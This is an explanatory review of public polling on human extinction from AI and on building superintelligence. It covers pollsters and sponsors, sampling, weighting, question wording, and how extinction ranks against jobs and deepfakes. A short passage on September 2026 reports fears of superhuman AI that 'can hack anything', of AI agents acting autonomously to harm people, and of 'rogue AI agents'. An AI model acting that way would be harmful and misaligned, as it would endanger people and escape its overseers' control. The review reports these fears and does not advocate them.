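# Public opinion on superintelligence and human extinction from AI: what the polls show

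## What the polls ask and the two ways they are read

Since spring 2023, pollsters have regularly asked the public, mostly Americans, whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity and whether anyone should build AI more capable than people. Market research firms, universities, news organisations and campaign groups have all run such polls. Some people who study the results see a public that fears for its survival and wants the AI companies held back. Others suspect that many respondents are giving quick answers to questions they had never thought about before the poll.

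*Superintelligence*, or superhuman AI, means AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. *Human-level AI* matches skilled humans across most mental tasks. Pollsters have no standard wording for either. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group that campaigns on AI, gave unusually full definitions. Before giving their opinions, respondents read that "expert-level" AI performs "as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks", while superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". They also read that many researchers think the step from one to the other could take months or even weeks, that proponents promise enormous benefits and that critics warn of extreme risks. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how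 people regard AI systems, gave no definitions in its 2023 survey because it wanted the public's own understanding of the words.

*Extinction risk* is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. Small differences in wording matter when polls ask about it. The polling firm YouGov asks about "the end of the human race on Earth". The Monmouth University Poll (2023) asks whether AI could "pose a threat to the existence of the human race", which is a weaker claim because a threat may never materialize. Other pollsters ask about a "catastrophic event", which nearly everyone might survive.

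### Who asks, and who pays

In 1987, Cambridge Reports asked whether AI would do more good than harm. An early poll on extinction came from Monmouth University in New Jersey, which sponsors its own polls. In the spring of 2015 it asked 1,005 adults how worried they were that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, and it repeated the question in January 2023. Other pollsters were still mostly asking about other subjects that winter: the list of US surveys kept by AI Impacts, a research group, has entries on jobs, regulation and machine-written text.

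In March 2023 FLI published an open letter calling on AI developers to pause work on their largest systems for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence open letter saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. YouGov was polling on extinction and the proposed pause by early April, and regular polling dates from then.

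YouGov, a UK-based polling and market research firm, publishes its own series of polls on the subject. As recently as September 2026, its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported a growing split by ideology. The firm also runs surveys for paying clients, so "a YouGov poll" can mean questions that someone else wrote.

One such client was the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that Daniel Colson founded in 2023. In its opening press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI said that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion" and that it would fill that role. In a later appeal for donations, AIPI reported about $1.6 million in grants over twelve months from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund, plus gifts from individuals. It set a base budget of $3.87 million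 for 2026, with roughly a quarter for polling, research and events, and defined success as a large increase in awareness of advanced AI in Congress and among the public.

FLI, founded in 2014, also campaigns, and does so more openly. It released its 2025 poll alongside a public call to prohibit superintelligence, and in February 2026 it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation.

Rethink Priorities is a nonprofit research group close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that takes extinction risk from AI seriously, but its staff wrote some of the most sceptical commentary on these polls. Jamie Elsey and David Moss, who wrote up its April 2023 survey, name no outside sponsor, though Peter Wildeford, who reviewed their draft, now heads policy at AIPI. The Sentience Institute runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality and Sentience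 (AIMS) survey. It is mainly interested in whether people would grant moral standing to AI, and it added questions on extinction and bans in 2023.

The remaining pollsters do not openly campaign on AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll, in Connecticut, worked with the university's computing and business schools on *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September 2026, CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), and Politico ran a poll that Landymore (2026) reported for the technology site Futurism in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, a stronger headline than most pollsters would choose. The online magazine The Argument also runs its own polls, under its director of political data, Lakshya Jain.

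A sponsor with a cause doesn't necessarily produce false numbers, but it chooses the questions and their wording. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) paid YouGov to repeat a set of its questions, and AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the results matched closely. This is decent evidence that AIPI's samples are sound, but it doesn't show whether the wording affected the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

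### Samples and margins

Most of these pollsters use *opt-in panels*, pools of people who signed up to take surveys. AIPI buys respondents through the Cint Exchange marketplace, and Rethink Priorities found its 2,444 respondents on the site Prolific. YouGov draws a random sample of people from a large government survey, then looks for members of its own panel who resemble them.

Volunteers differ from the population, so pollsters *weight* the answers. If people without a degree make up too little of the sample, each of their answers counts for more than one. AIPI weights by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method called multilevel regression and poststratification. It used a statistical model to estimate how answers vary with traits such as age, income, party and state, then applied those estimates to the actual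 make-up of the country.

Weighting can correct a sample only for traits the pollster has measured. In Britain, opt-in panels have produced much higher estimates of problem gambling than random samples have, presumably because people who gamble online are also more likely to join online panels. Something similar could distort answers about AI, though it isn't obvious in which direction. Elsey and Moss found that infrequent internet users were, if anything, more concerned about AI than heavy users, but they could not reach the roughly 7% of American adults who never go online.

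A *probability-based* sample avoids much of this trouble. The pollster picks people at random, so nearly everyone has a known chance of being invited. Monmouth did this by telephone. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania used a standing online panel for its *AI Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults.

The *margin of error* measures the uncertainty that comes from chance in who gets sampled. If a pollster could repeat the survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample of *n* people and an answer near 50%, the margin is roughly 1/√*n*, or about 3 points for 1,000 people. Weighting widens the margin because some people's answers count more than others'. It multiplies the margin by the square root of what statisticians call the design effect. For Annenberg's 1,330 respondents, the simple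 formula gives 2.7 points. Multiplying that by the square root of the survey's design effect, √1.68 or about 1.3, gives the 3.5 points that Annenberg reports. Weighting raised the margin for Monmouth's 2023 poll of 805 people from about 3.5 points to 5.7.

Not every pollster corrects the margin of error for weighting. Bryson Gillette weighted its sample of 2,000 but reports ±2.2 points, which is what the simple formula gives without the correction, so the real margin is probably wider. The figure is even more approximate for an opt-in panel, because the formula assumes a random sample. The margin also covers only sampling error. Monmouth warns that "question wording and practical difficulties in conducting surveys can introduce error or bias".

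Pollsters also survey different populations. YouGov's first poll on extinction covered 20,810 US adults, and its second covered 1,000 adult citizens. The Argument polls registered voters, and AIPI polls likely voters, meaning people it expects to turn out. Voters are older than adults in general. In AIPI's June 2026 survey, general concern about AI rose with age, while in YouGov's second poll, concern about extinction fell with age. A poll of voters might therefore overstate general concern about AI among all adults and understate their concern about extinction.

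### Four kinds of question

Pollsters use a *concern question* to find out how worried people are. YouGov asks about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" and offers answers ranging down from "very concerned". Several others have copied this question.

A *likelihood question* is about probability. Rethink Priorities asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction in the next 10 years, and then in the next 50. YouGov's April 2023 question gave no time frame, so a respondent thinking of the year 3000 could reasonably have answered "somewhat likely".

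In a *ranking question*, people have to choose among the options. Rethink Priorities had people pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list that included nuclear war, climate change, an asteroid, a pandemic and AI. In Britain, YouGov lets people choose up to three causes, as Rethink Priorities notes in a British poll of its own. The number of choices affects the results, because a danger that almost everybody ranks second could come last when people can pick only one. Political pollsters use a similar question to measure *salience*, which is how much an issue is on people's minds when nobody prompts them. The Argument, for example, had voters name their top two issues.

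In a *policy question*, pollsters ask what should be done, such as whether people support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Some pollsters present a statement and ask whether people agree. In June 2026, AIPI did this with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. This format is prone to *acquiescence*, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey puts forward. A forced choice between two policies reduces that problem. AIPI also used this format, asking people to choose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, and then between mandatory safety standards and a ban.

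### Two readings of the answers

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and AIPI hold that the public has understood the danger and that the companies are defying the public's wishes. FLI's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports "a clear disconnect" between what the leading AI companies say they are building and what Americans want. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes FLI's president, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% who favoured fast, unregulated development from 100, in which case his 95% includes the undecided and people content to let companies carry on as with any other product. Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, calls the companies' path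 "wildly out of step with what the public wants". He says that nobody building these systems had asked humanity for permission, but that FLI did ask and people "think it's unacceptable".

Colson said much the same at AIPI's launch, describing "a broad consensus among Americans" that policymakers must decide what path AI takes. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network says voters of every party are "deeply concerned about the risks of AI and want lawmakers to act". The two groups differ on the remedy. FLI wants superintelligence prohibited until it has public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. In its 2026 report, AIPI interprets the support it found for a temporary ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

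Survey researchers tend to be warier. Elsey and Moss wanted to be sure that such questions bring out "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions", which people make up on the spot when asked. The topic was new to most respondents, and even the word "concerned" is ambiguous. Someone who is "very concerned" about extinction from AI may mean that it is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they lose sleep over it. A reader of the headline will probably assume the last. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review that draws on a database of 218 studies, warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. They also note that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

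When YouGov's first numbers came out, critics on internet forums argued that people asked about an idea they know nothing about will always give an answer, but that the answer will be easy to sway and won't change their vote. They pointed to climate change, where a majority of young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, yet Europe's green parties saw no great surge. Others replied that most people have no settled belief about most political topics, so it is odd to hold AI to a higher standard, and that the answers at least indicate which way opinion would go if the subject became prominent. That reply seems fair, though it implies that the subject was not yet prominent.

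Political analysts have reached a similar view from election polling. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, argues that the danger "stays theoretical" as long as voters see no effect of AI in their own lives. He expects opinion to move fast once the harm is real. AIPI conceded in 2023 that AI was "less salient as a political issue than other topics". *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which supports stronger rules, therefore argues for mobilising the public around everyday harms such as lost jobs, because these can give AI the political weight it lacks.

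The disagreement depends on three questions that polls can at least partly answer. The first is how many people fear extinction from AI, and whether that number holds steady when the wording changes. It should if FLI and AIPI are right, and it should vary widely if the answers are pseudo-opinions. The second is how people rank extinction against lost jobs, misinformation and other nearer harms. The third is whether people who fear extinction also want to stop superintelligence, and whether they still do when the poll offers a milder option.

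## How many people fear extinction, and how far the wording decides the answer

The longest run of comparable figures comes from one question about concern. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were either very concerned (19%) or somewhat concerned (27%).

Critics said at the time that the poll had led people to that answer. Just before the question, respondents had considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and had read about tech leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". So YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens without that lead-in. YouGov first asked about human extinction from any cause, then listed AI among nine possible causes, and put the concern question only to people who hadn't called extinction by AI impossible (10% had). The result was 46%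 again, which is fairly good evidence that the question order didn't produce the number.

Concern then fell from 43% of 1,989 adults in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023) to 36% of 1,110 adults a year later, a YouGov result that MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports. YouGov (2025) found 37% in March 2025 and 43% of 1,112 adult citizens that June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% of 1,099 in a poll that ended on 2 April 2026.

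Some of these movements are too large to be luck. Take the rise from 36% in late 2024 to 43% in June 2025. The June poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, and the earlier poll was almost exactly the same size, so assume 4 points for it too. The margin on the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

The 7-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Starting from the lowest poll in the series makes the rise look larger, but the March 2025 figure was only a point higher. The earlier fall, from 46% to 36%, is even less likely to be due to chance, because the first poll was so large that its margin of error was under a point.

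Fear of extinction has grown since 2024, but by spring 2026 it had only returned to the level of April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter calling for a pause.

Liberals and conservatives have also diverged, which the national figure doesn't show. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. YouGov reports that by September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%. A poll of about 1,000 people includes perhaps 250 liberals, so the margin of error for that group is about 8 points, well below the 19-point rise. If liberals are about a quarter of adults, their shift alone would add roughly 5 points to the national figure.

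How partisan the fear looks depends on what pollsters ask. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in early 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The gap is much wider on AI risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September poll for *The Economist* in which 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called those risks very serious. "AI risks" can include jobs, privacy and the power of tech companies, so the parties may differ more on those than on survival.

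### The polls of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 a researcher named David Coxon resigned in protest from Anthropic, a leading AI company. Landymore reports that he accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The next day Lost Coast Outpost, a local news site in northern California, polled its readers in *POLL! Are You Worried That A.I. Might Kill Us All?* (2026), which quoted Coxon's post on X: "There will soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything." Within days of the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

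The warnings reached people who don't follow the industry. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who was walking home from the school drop-off when she came across them on her phone and stopped in the street.

The London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Asked about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17% called it "almost certain", 20% significant and 26% moderate, while 22% saw very little risk or none. Harris voters were more likely than Trump voters to see at least a moderate risk (70% to 60%), but the two groups were equally likely to choose "almost certain". The reported margin of error of ±2.2 points, like Bryson Gillette's, seems to leave out the correction for weighting.

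On 18 September, CBS News reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The Quinnipiac University Poll reported the highest figure of the month on 30 September: 38% of adults were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings.

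The warnings probably contributed to all this. About half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity really believe it, while 26% took such statements for marketing. But the timing isn't enough to isolate the warnings' effect, because people had other alarming news to react to, such as the recent warnings about "rogue AI agents" that Quinnipiac mentions. Neither Politico nor Quinnipiac used YouGov's wording, so the difference between their figures and the spring's 45% doesn't measure the effect of September's events.

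One comparison over time suggests that the warnings had a limited effect. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. Any effect the warnings had was therefore on views about the fate of humanity, with hardly any on views about daily life.

It is harder to tell whether the fear lasted. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported on 8 October that 64% of respondents to a poll from the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research said AI is developing too fast. That fits with lasting worry about extinction, but people can also think so because of their jobs or their children's homework. Pollsters will need to ask the extinction questions again to find out.

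### How much the wording moves the number

In Politico's poll, 63% of Americans see a serious danger from AI if "moderate" answers are counted with the two stronger ones, and 37% do if they are not. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) used the larger figure and described it as fear. Respondents had rated a risk, though, and someone who rates a risk as moderate may not be afraid of it.

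There is no correct place to draw the line, because people don't share a scale for these words. A 5% chance of rain is negligible, but one person might call a 5% chance that everyone dies "moderate" and another might call it "significant".

The deadline in the question matters even more. In April 2023, the month of YouGov's first polls, Rethink Priorities found that 9% of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov's second poll set no deadline, and 44% called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely. The two pollsters used different answer scales, so the deadline can't account for the whole gap, but YouGov found the same pattern within a single poll. When it asked about the end of humanity from any cause, 18% thought it at least somewhat likely in the next decade and 51% in the next thousand years.

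Softer wording produces higher figures. In AIPI's 2023 polling, 76% of voters believed that AI could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race, compared with Rethink Priorities' 9% the same year. These results are compatible, since someone can think that AI *could eventually* threaten humanity and that it almost certainly won't kill everyone by 2033.

Even two questions about likelihood that set no time frame can get very different answers. In October 2025, 53% of adults in a Yahoo/YouGov poll thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity. In The Argument's poll the following summer, Jain reports, 27% of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The Argument polled only voters, who tend to be older, which may explain some of the gap. Respondents may also have read "destroy humanity" more loosely than "go extinct", since it could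 include a ruined civilisation with survivors. It's hard to believe that fear halved in seven months, given that every pollster found it high that September.

The table sorts results from 2025 and 2026 by the type of question.

| Type | Poll | Who answered | Outcome in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | YouGov, June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | AI causes the end of the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
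| Concern | YouGov, February–March 2026 | 2,177 adult citizens | "A technology" causes the end of the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | AI causes the end of the human race | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern | Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
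| Likelihood | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | AI destroys humanity | 53% likely |
| Likelihood | The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity goes extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Likelihood | Politico/Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI could destroy humanity | 37% significant risk or almost certain; 63% with "moderate" |

Part of the gap between the 45% who were concerned in YouGov's spring poll and the 73% in Quinnipiac's comes from how pollsters handle people with no opinion. In YouGov's poll, 18% chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents failed to give an answer. If the unsure are excluded from YouGov's figures, 45 out of every 83 people with an opinion were concerned, or 54%, which closes about a third of the gap. The rest is some mixture of a weaker claim ("could potentially threaten"), a different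 way of reaching people and a real change in opinion over the summer, but we can't tell from these polls how much each contributed.

### What "concerned" means

Elsey and Moss complained that the word "concerned" can express either how likely an outcome is or how bad it would be. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction from AI is one in a million might say they are "not at all" concerned about "the possibility", because they don't expect it to happen. They might also say "very", because extinction would be very bad and they don't want to sound callous. People answer according to what they think the pollster wants to know. Critics of the wording expected this ambiguity to raise reported concern somewhat.

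How bad extinction would be probably does affect how concerned people say they are, but it can't explain most of their answers. YouGov's second poll asked about nine causes of the same outcome, the end of the human race. If people were only reporting how bad that would be, they should have been about equally concerned about every cause. Instead, the share who were concerned ranged from 25% for an alien invasion to 66% for nuclear weapons. People were evidently also considering something else, presumably how likely each cause was.

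How much people worry about a threat also depends on more than how likely they think it is. Although 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, only 42% were concerned about one. Perhaps believers who expect the Last Judgment don't worry about it.

Asking whether extinction is plausible avoids measuring how bad people think it would be. In Britain, YouGov's *Daily Question* (2026) for 10 September asked whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". But this wording is vague, since someone who puts the chance at 2% could reasonably pick either answer.

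### Do people just agree?

Acquiescence would inflate every figure in the table, and there are two rough ways to look for it.

One way to test whether people mean these answers is to ask about something far-fetched. In 2023, a quarter of YouGov's respondents called an alien invasion at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Some of them no doubt believe it, especially as the question set no deadline. But if a good part of that 25% simply picked an agreeable answer, a good part of the 44% who said the same of AI may have done so too. We can't correct for this by subtracting one figure from the other, because nobody knows how many respondents sincerely believe in hostile aliens. Still, the comparison suggests that people can answer "somewhat likely" without much conviction.

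The second check is whether people agree with claims that are in tension. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) reports that in the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence". At least 14% of respondents must have called both likely, since the two figures add up to 114%.

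Those people weren't necessarily confused. AI that is dumber than we are could still destroy humanity if somebody put it in charge of nuclear weapons, and "somewhat likely" may mean a one-in-three chance to some people, in which case two incompatible things can both be somewhat likely. The Yahoo result more clearly contradicts a YouGov poll from five months later, in which 54% said that AI was already more intelligent than people or was likely to become so eventually. Majorities of two similar samples thus endorsed opposite predictions, depending on which one the poll presented. Opinion may have shifted between the polls, but I'd be surprised if that were the main reason.

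Naming a danger seems to have a similar effect. Early in its second 2023 poll, before mentioning any particular cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. At least 23% of the sample therefore expressed concern about nuclear extinction but not about extinction in general. YouGov likens this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. A more charitable explanation is that naming nuclear weapons reminded people of a danger they do take seriously.

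### Can a flawed question still measure change?

Defenders of the polls can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that a poll with a constant bias still shows whether opinion is changing. If YouGov's wording always adds ten points from people who answer out of politeness or confusion, those points cancel out when one poll is subtracted from another, and the recovery from 36% to 45% still holds.

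Some evidence also suggests that the answers reflect something specific to AI. In 2023, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons, at 70% and 69%, so the frequent users weren't just agreeing with everything. MarketingProfs reports that in late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. If the fear were only a reflex in people who had never thought about the subject, it should be weaker in people who had. However, adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI, with no such gap on nuclear weapons, and younger people presumably use AI more, so age may explain some of the difference between users and non-users.

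The reply also depends on the error staying the same from one poll to the next, and it may not. The share answering "not sure" rose from 11% in YouGov's poll of November 2023 to 18% in the spring of 2026, which we would not expect if more than two years of news had helped people make up their minds. The split between liberals and conservatives is also hard to interpret. President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, so a liberal who says "very concerned" in 2026 may be reporting a higher estimate of the danger or expressing a low opinion of Trump and the AI companies, and YouGov's question does not distinguish between the two.

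## Extinction compared with jobs, misinformation and deepfakes

When pollsters list several harms from AI, extinction is near the bottom in public concern. In June 2025, YouGov found that 16% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 63% were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes. Half were very concerned about people growing more dependent on technology, and 46% about a loss of face-to-face contact.

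YouGov found the same order in early 2026 when it asked about technology in general. In that poll, 41% were at least somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 84% for misinformation, 83% for privacy and 79% for children's development. People who had worked in the technology industry gave similar answers (43% for extinction, 86% for misinformation), so industry experience doesn't seem to change the order. Worries about AI in Britain also centre on privacy and trust, according to YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*.

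Most adults in a probability-based panel expected AI to cause nearer harms. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 69% expected AI to be bad for personal privacy over the next ten years, 58% for jobs, and 51% for the accuracy of news and information online. The questions didn't cover extinction.

Travis M.'s *Study Report*, published on the website Clearer Thinking, has the longest list of concerns. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, including deepfakes, came first, followed by scams, authoritarian control and the loss of jobs. Extinction had no item of its own. The closest item was superintelligence, which came 13th. Participants read that it could gain "the power to shape civilization", perhaps in harmful ways. "Ceding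 of more and more control to AIs" came 7th, but that item was about AI gradually taking over decisions, such as what people watch on YouTube, which is a much milder idea than a machine that nobody can switch off.

The exact ranks are uncertain because there were only 403 participants. The top three concerns were rated clearly higher than the bottom twelve, but many neighbouring items were too close to separate. Superintelligence ranked 13th, but its average rating was still above 2, or "somewhat concerned".

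Half of the participants also read a longer description of each concern, and the one for superintelligence ended by saying that all life on Earth could die. Average concern across the 16 items was 0.14 points higher among participants who read the descriptions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring for pollsters who give respondents alarming background information, although the average could hide a larger effect on a single item.

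| Poll | Extinction or superintelligence | Misinformation and deepfakes | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, June 2025 | 16% very concerned; 43% very or somewhat | Deepfakes: 63% very concerned | 35% of workers concerned about losing their own job or hours |
| Travis M., October 2025, rank among 16 concerns | Superintelligence 13th; ceding control 7th | 1st | 4th |
| YouGov, February–March 2026, any technology | 41% very or somewhat concerned | Misinformation: 84% very or somewhat concerned | – |
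| Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026 | – | 51% expect harm to the accuracy of online news and information | 58% expect harm to employment; 29% of adults worried about their own job or hours |

### Whose job?

Jobs can rank above or below extinction in polls, depending on whether the question is about jobs in general or the respondent's own. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025), 62% expected AI to destroy more jobs than it created, but only 22% of employed people were worried about their current job. Two months earlier, 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or hours, while 43% of adults were concerned about extinction. These last two figures are a poor basis for saying that Americans fear extinction more than losing their jobs, because the job question covers only the respondent's own work, not a threat to everyone.

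Other surveys also find that people worry more about AI's effects on society than on themselves. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of 2,519 adults saw AI as highly risky for society, while 24% saw it as highly risky for themselves. In the Clearer Thinking study, 43% of participants were more concerned about society than about their own lives, and only 2.4% said the reverse. Annenberg's 29% understates the worry among workers, because 30% of its respondents weren't working. Among those who were, about 41% worried about their own job or hours, still well below the 58% who expected harm to jobs in general.

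People may judge their own prospects from experience and the country's from the news. Pollsters ask about "the human race", so people probably answer as they would any other question about society, even though extinction would kill them too. Fewer might say they were worried that AI would kill them personally.

In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Humans were chosen by 52% and AI agents by 33%. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, concluded that Americans are "much more worried" about people misusing AI. That slightly overstates the result, because the question didn't measure how much more worried they were. In the same poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, so at least 40% of respondents had that concern but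 didn't choose the agents. Those who chose humans may also have had an equally large disaster in mind, since someone could use AI to design a lethal virus.

### Does one fear crowd out another?

Some critics of extinction warnings argue that the warnings distract the public from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this distraction benefits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether the warnings have this distracting effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

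Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI's existential threats, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not tone. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

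The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen.

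One result did suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the May experiment, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after the correction. The larger June experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, with a margin of error of about 0.3. A fall of 0.42 is outside that margin, so the May result was probably a fluke or specific to that experiment.

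The ratings also suggest that extinction may rank so low because people doubt it will happen. Participants thought existential harms less likely than immediate ones, but rated the two about equal in impact. It's strange that people would rate an existential disaster as no more significant than the harms AI does today. Perhaps the scale was too short to show the difference, since someone who had already given misinformation a 9 could rate extinction only one point higher.

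*worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, states the broader lesson in its title. The essay notes that Hoes announced the result with the phrase "sci-fi doom", so any bias on her part would have worked against the finding. The Clearer Thinking data also fit this view. Every pair of its 16 concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried more about one harm tended to worry more about the others. Some of that correlation may just reflect respondents' habit of ticking high numbers.

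The experiments are less informative about attention, which is more limited than concern. Someone can rate two harms 9 on separate scales, but a newspaper has one front page and a regulator has limited staff. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether it occurs in funding, expertise and regulation.

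### AI among the causes of extinction

In polls on the causes of human extinction, Americans choose AI less often than nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic or an asteroid. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the single most likely cause in April 2023, 42% chose nuclear war, 27% climate change, 9% an asteroid, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI. In August 2025, YouGov let 1,128 adult citizens choose up to three causes from a longer list, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic, 22% an asteroid, 16% "robots / artificial intelligence" and 15% a volcano or tsunami.

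These figures are far below the 44% who called extinction by AI at least somewhat likely in YouGov's April 2023 poll. Most of the difference comes from the question format. Suppose everyone put the chance of extinction at 10% from nuclear war and 8% from AI. They might all call AI a serious threat if asked to rate each danger separately, but none would name it if asked for only the most likely cause. YouGov let respondents choose up to three causes, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, and those who named any cause named about 2.3 on average.

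So the 4% doesn't mean that 96% of people dismiss the danger. But the format can't explain AI's rank, because AI still came below asteroids and far below nuclear weapons when YouGov had people rate each cause separately in 2023. The same four dangers ranked ahead of AI in both 2023 and 2025, despite two years of AI news in between.

A ranking also depends on what else is on the list. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats named AI. That gap could be chance, but Rethink Priorities had found one in the same direction in 2023, with 6% and 3%. When YouGov asked about concern instead in September 2026, liberals were far more likely than conservatives to be worried. Opinion had moved by then, but climate change probably explains part of the contrast between the rankings and the answers on concern. In the 2025 ranking, 56% of Democrats and only 12% of Republicans named climate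 change, so Republicans had more choices left for other dangers.

The public ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, but forecasters ranked it first as a cause of global catastrophe. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities report compared its poll results with forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Forecasters there gave AI a 46% chance of being the cause if a global catastrophe occurred, ahead of nuclear war at 31%. The forecasts are probabilities, while the poll results are shares of people naming a cause of extinction, so only the order is comparable.

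### What voters put first

Few voters who think extinction from AI is likely treat AI as a political priority. Jain reports that in The Argument's poll of early summer 2026, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, so only about 2% thought it likely and put AI in their top two.

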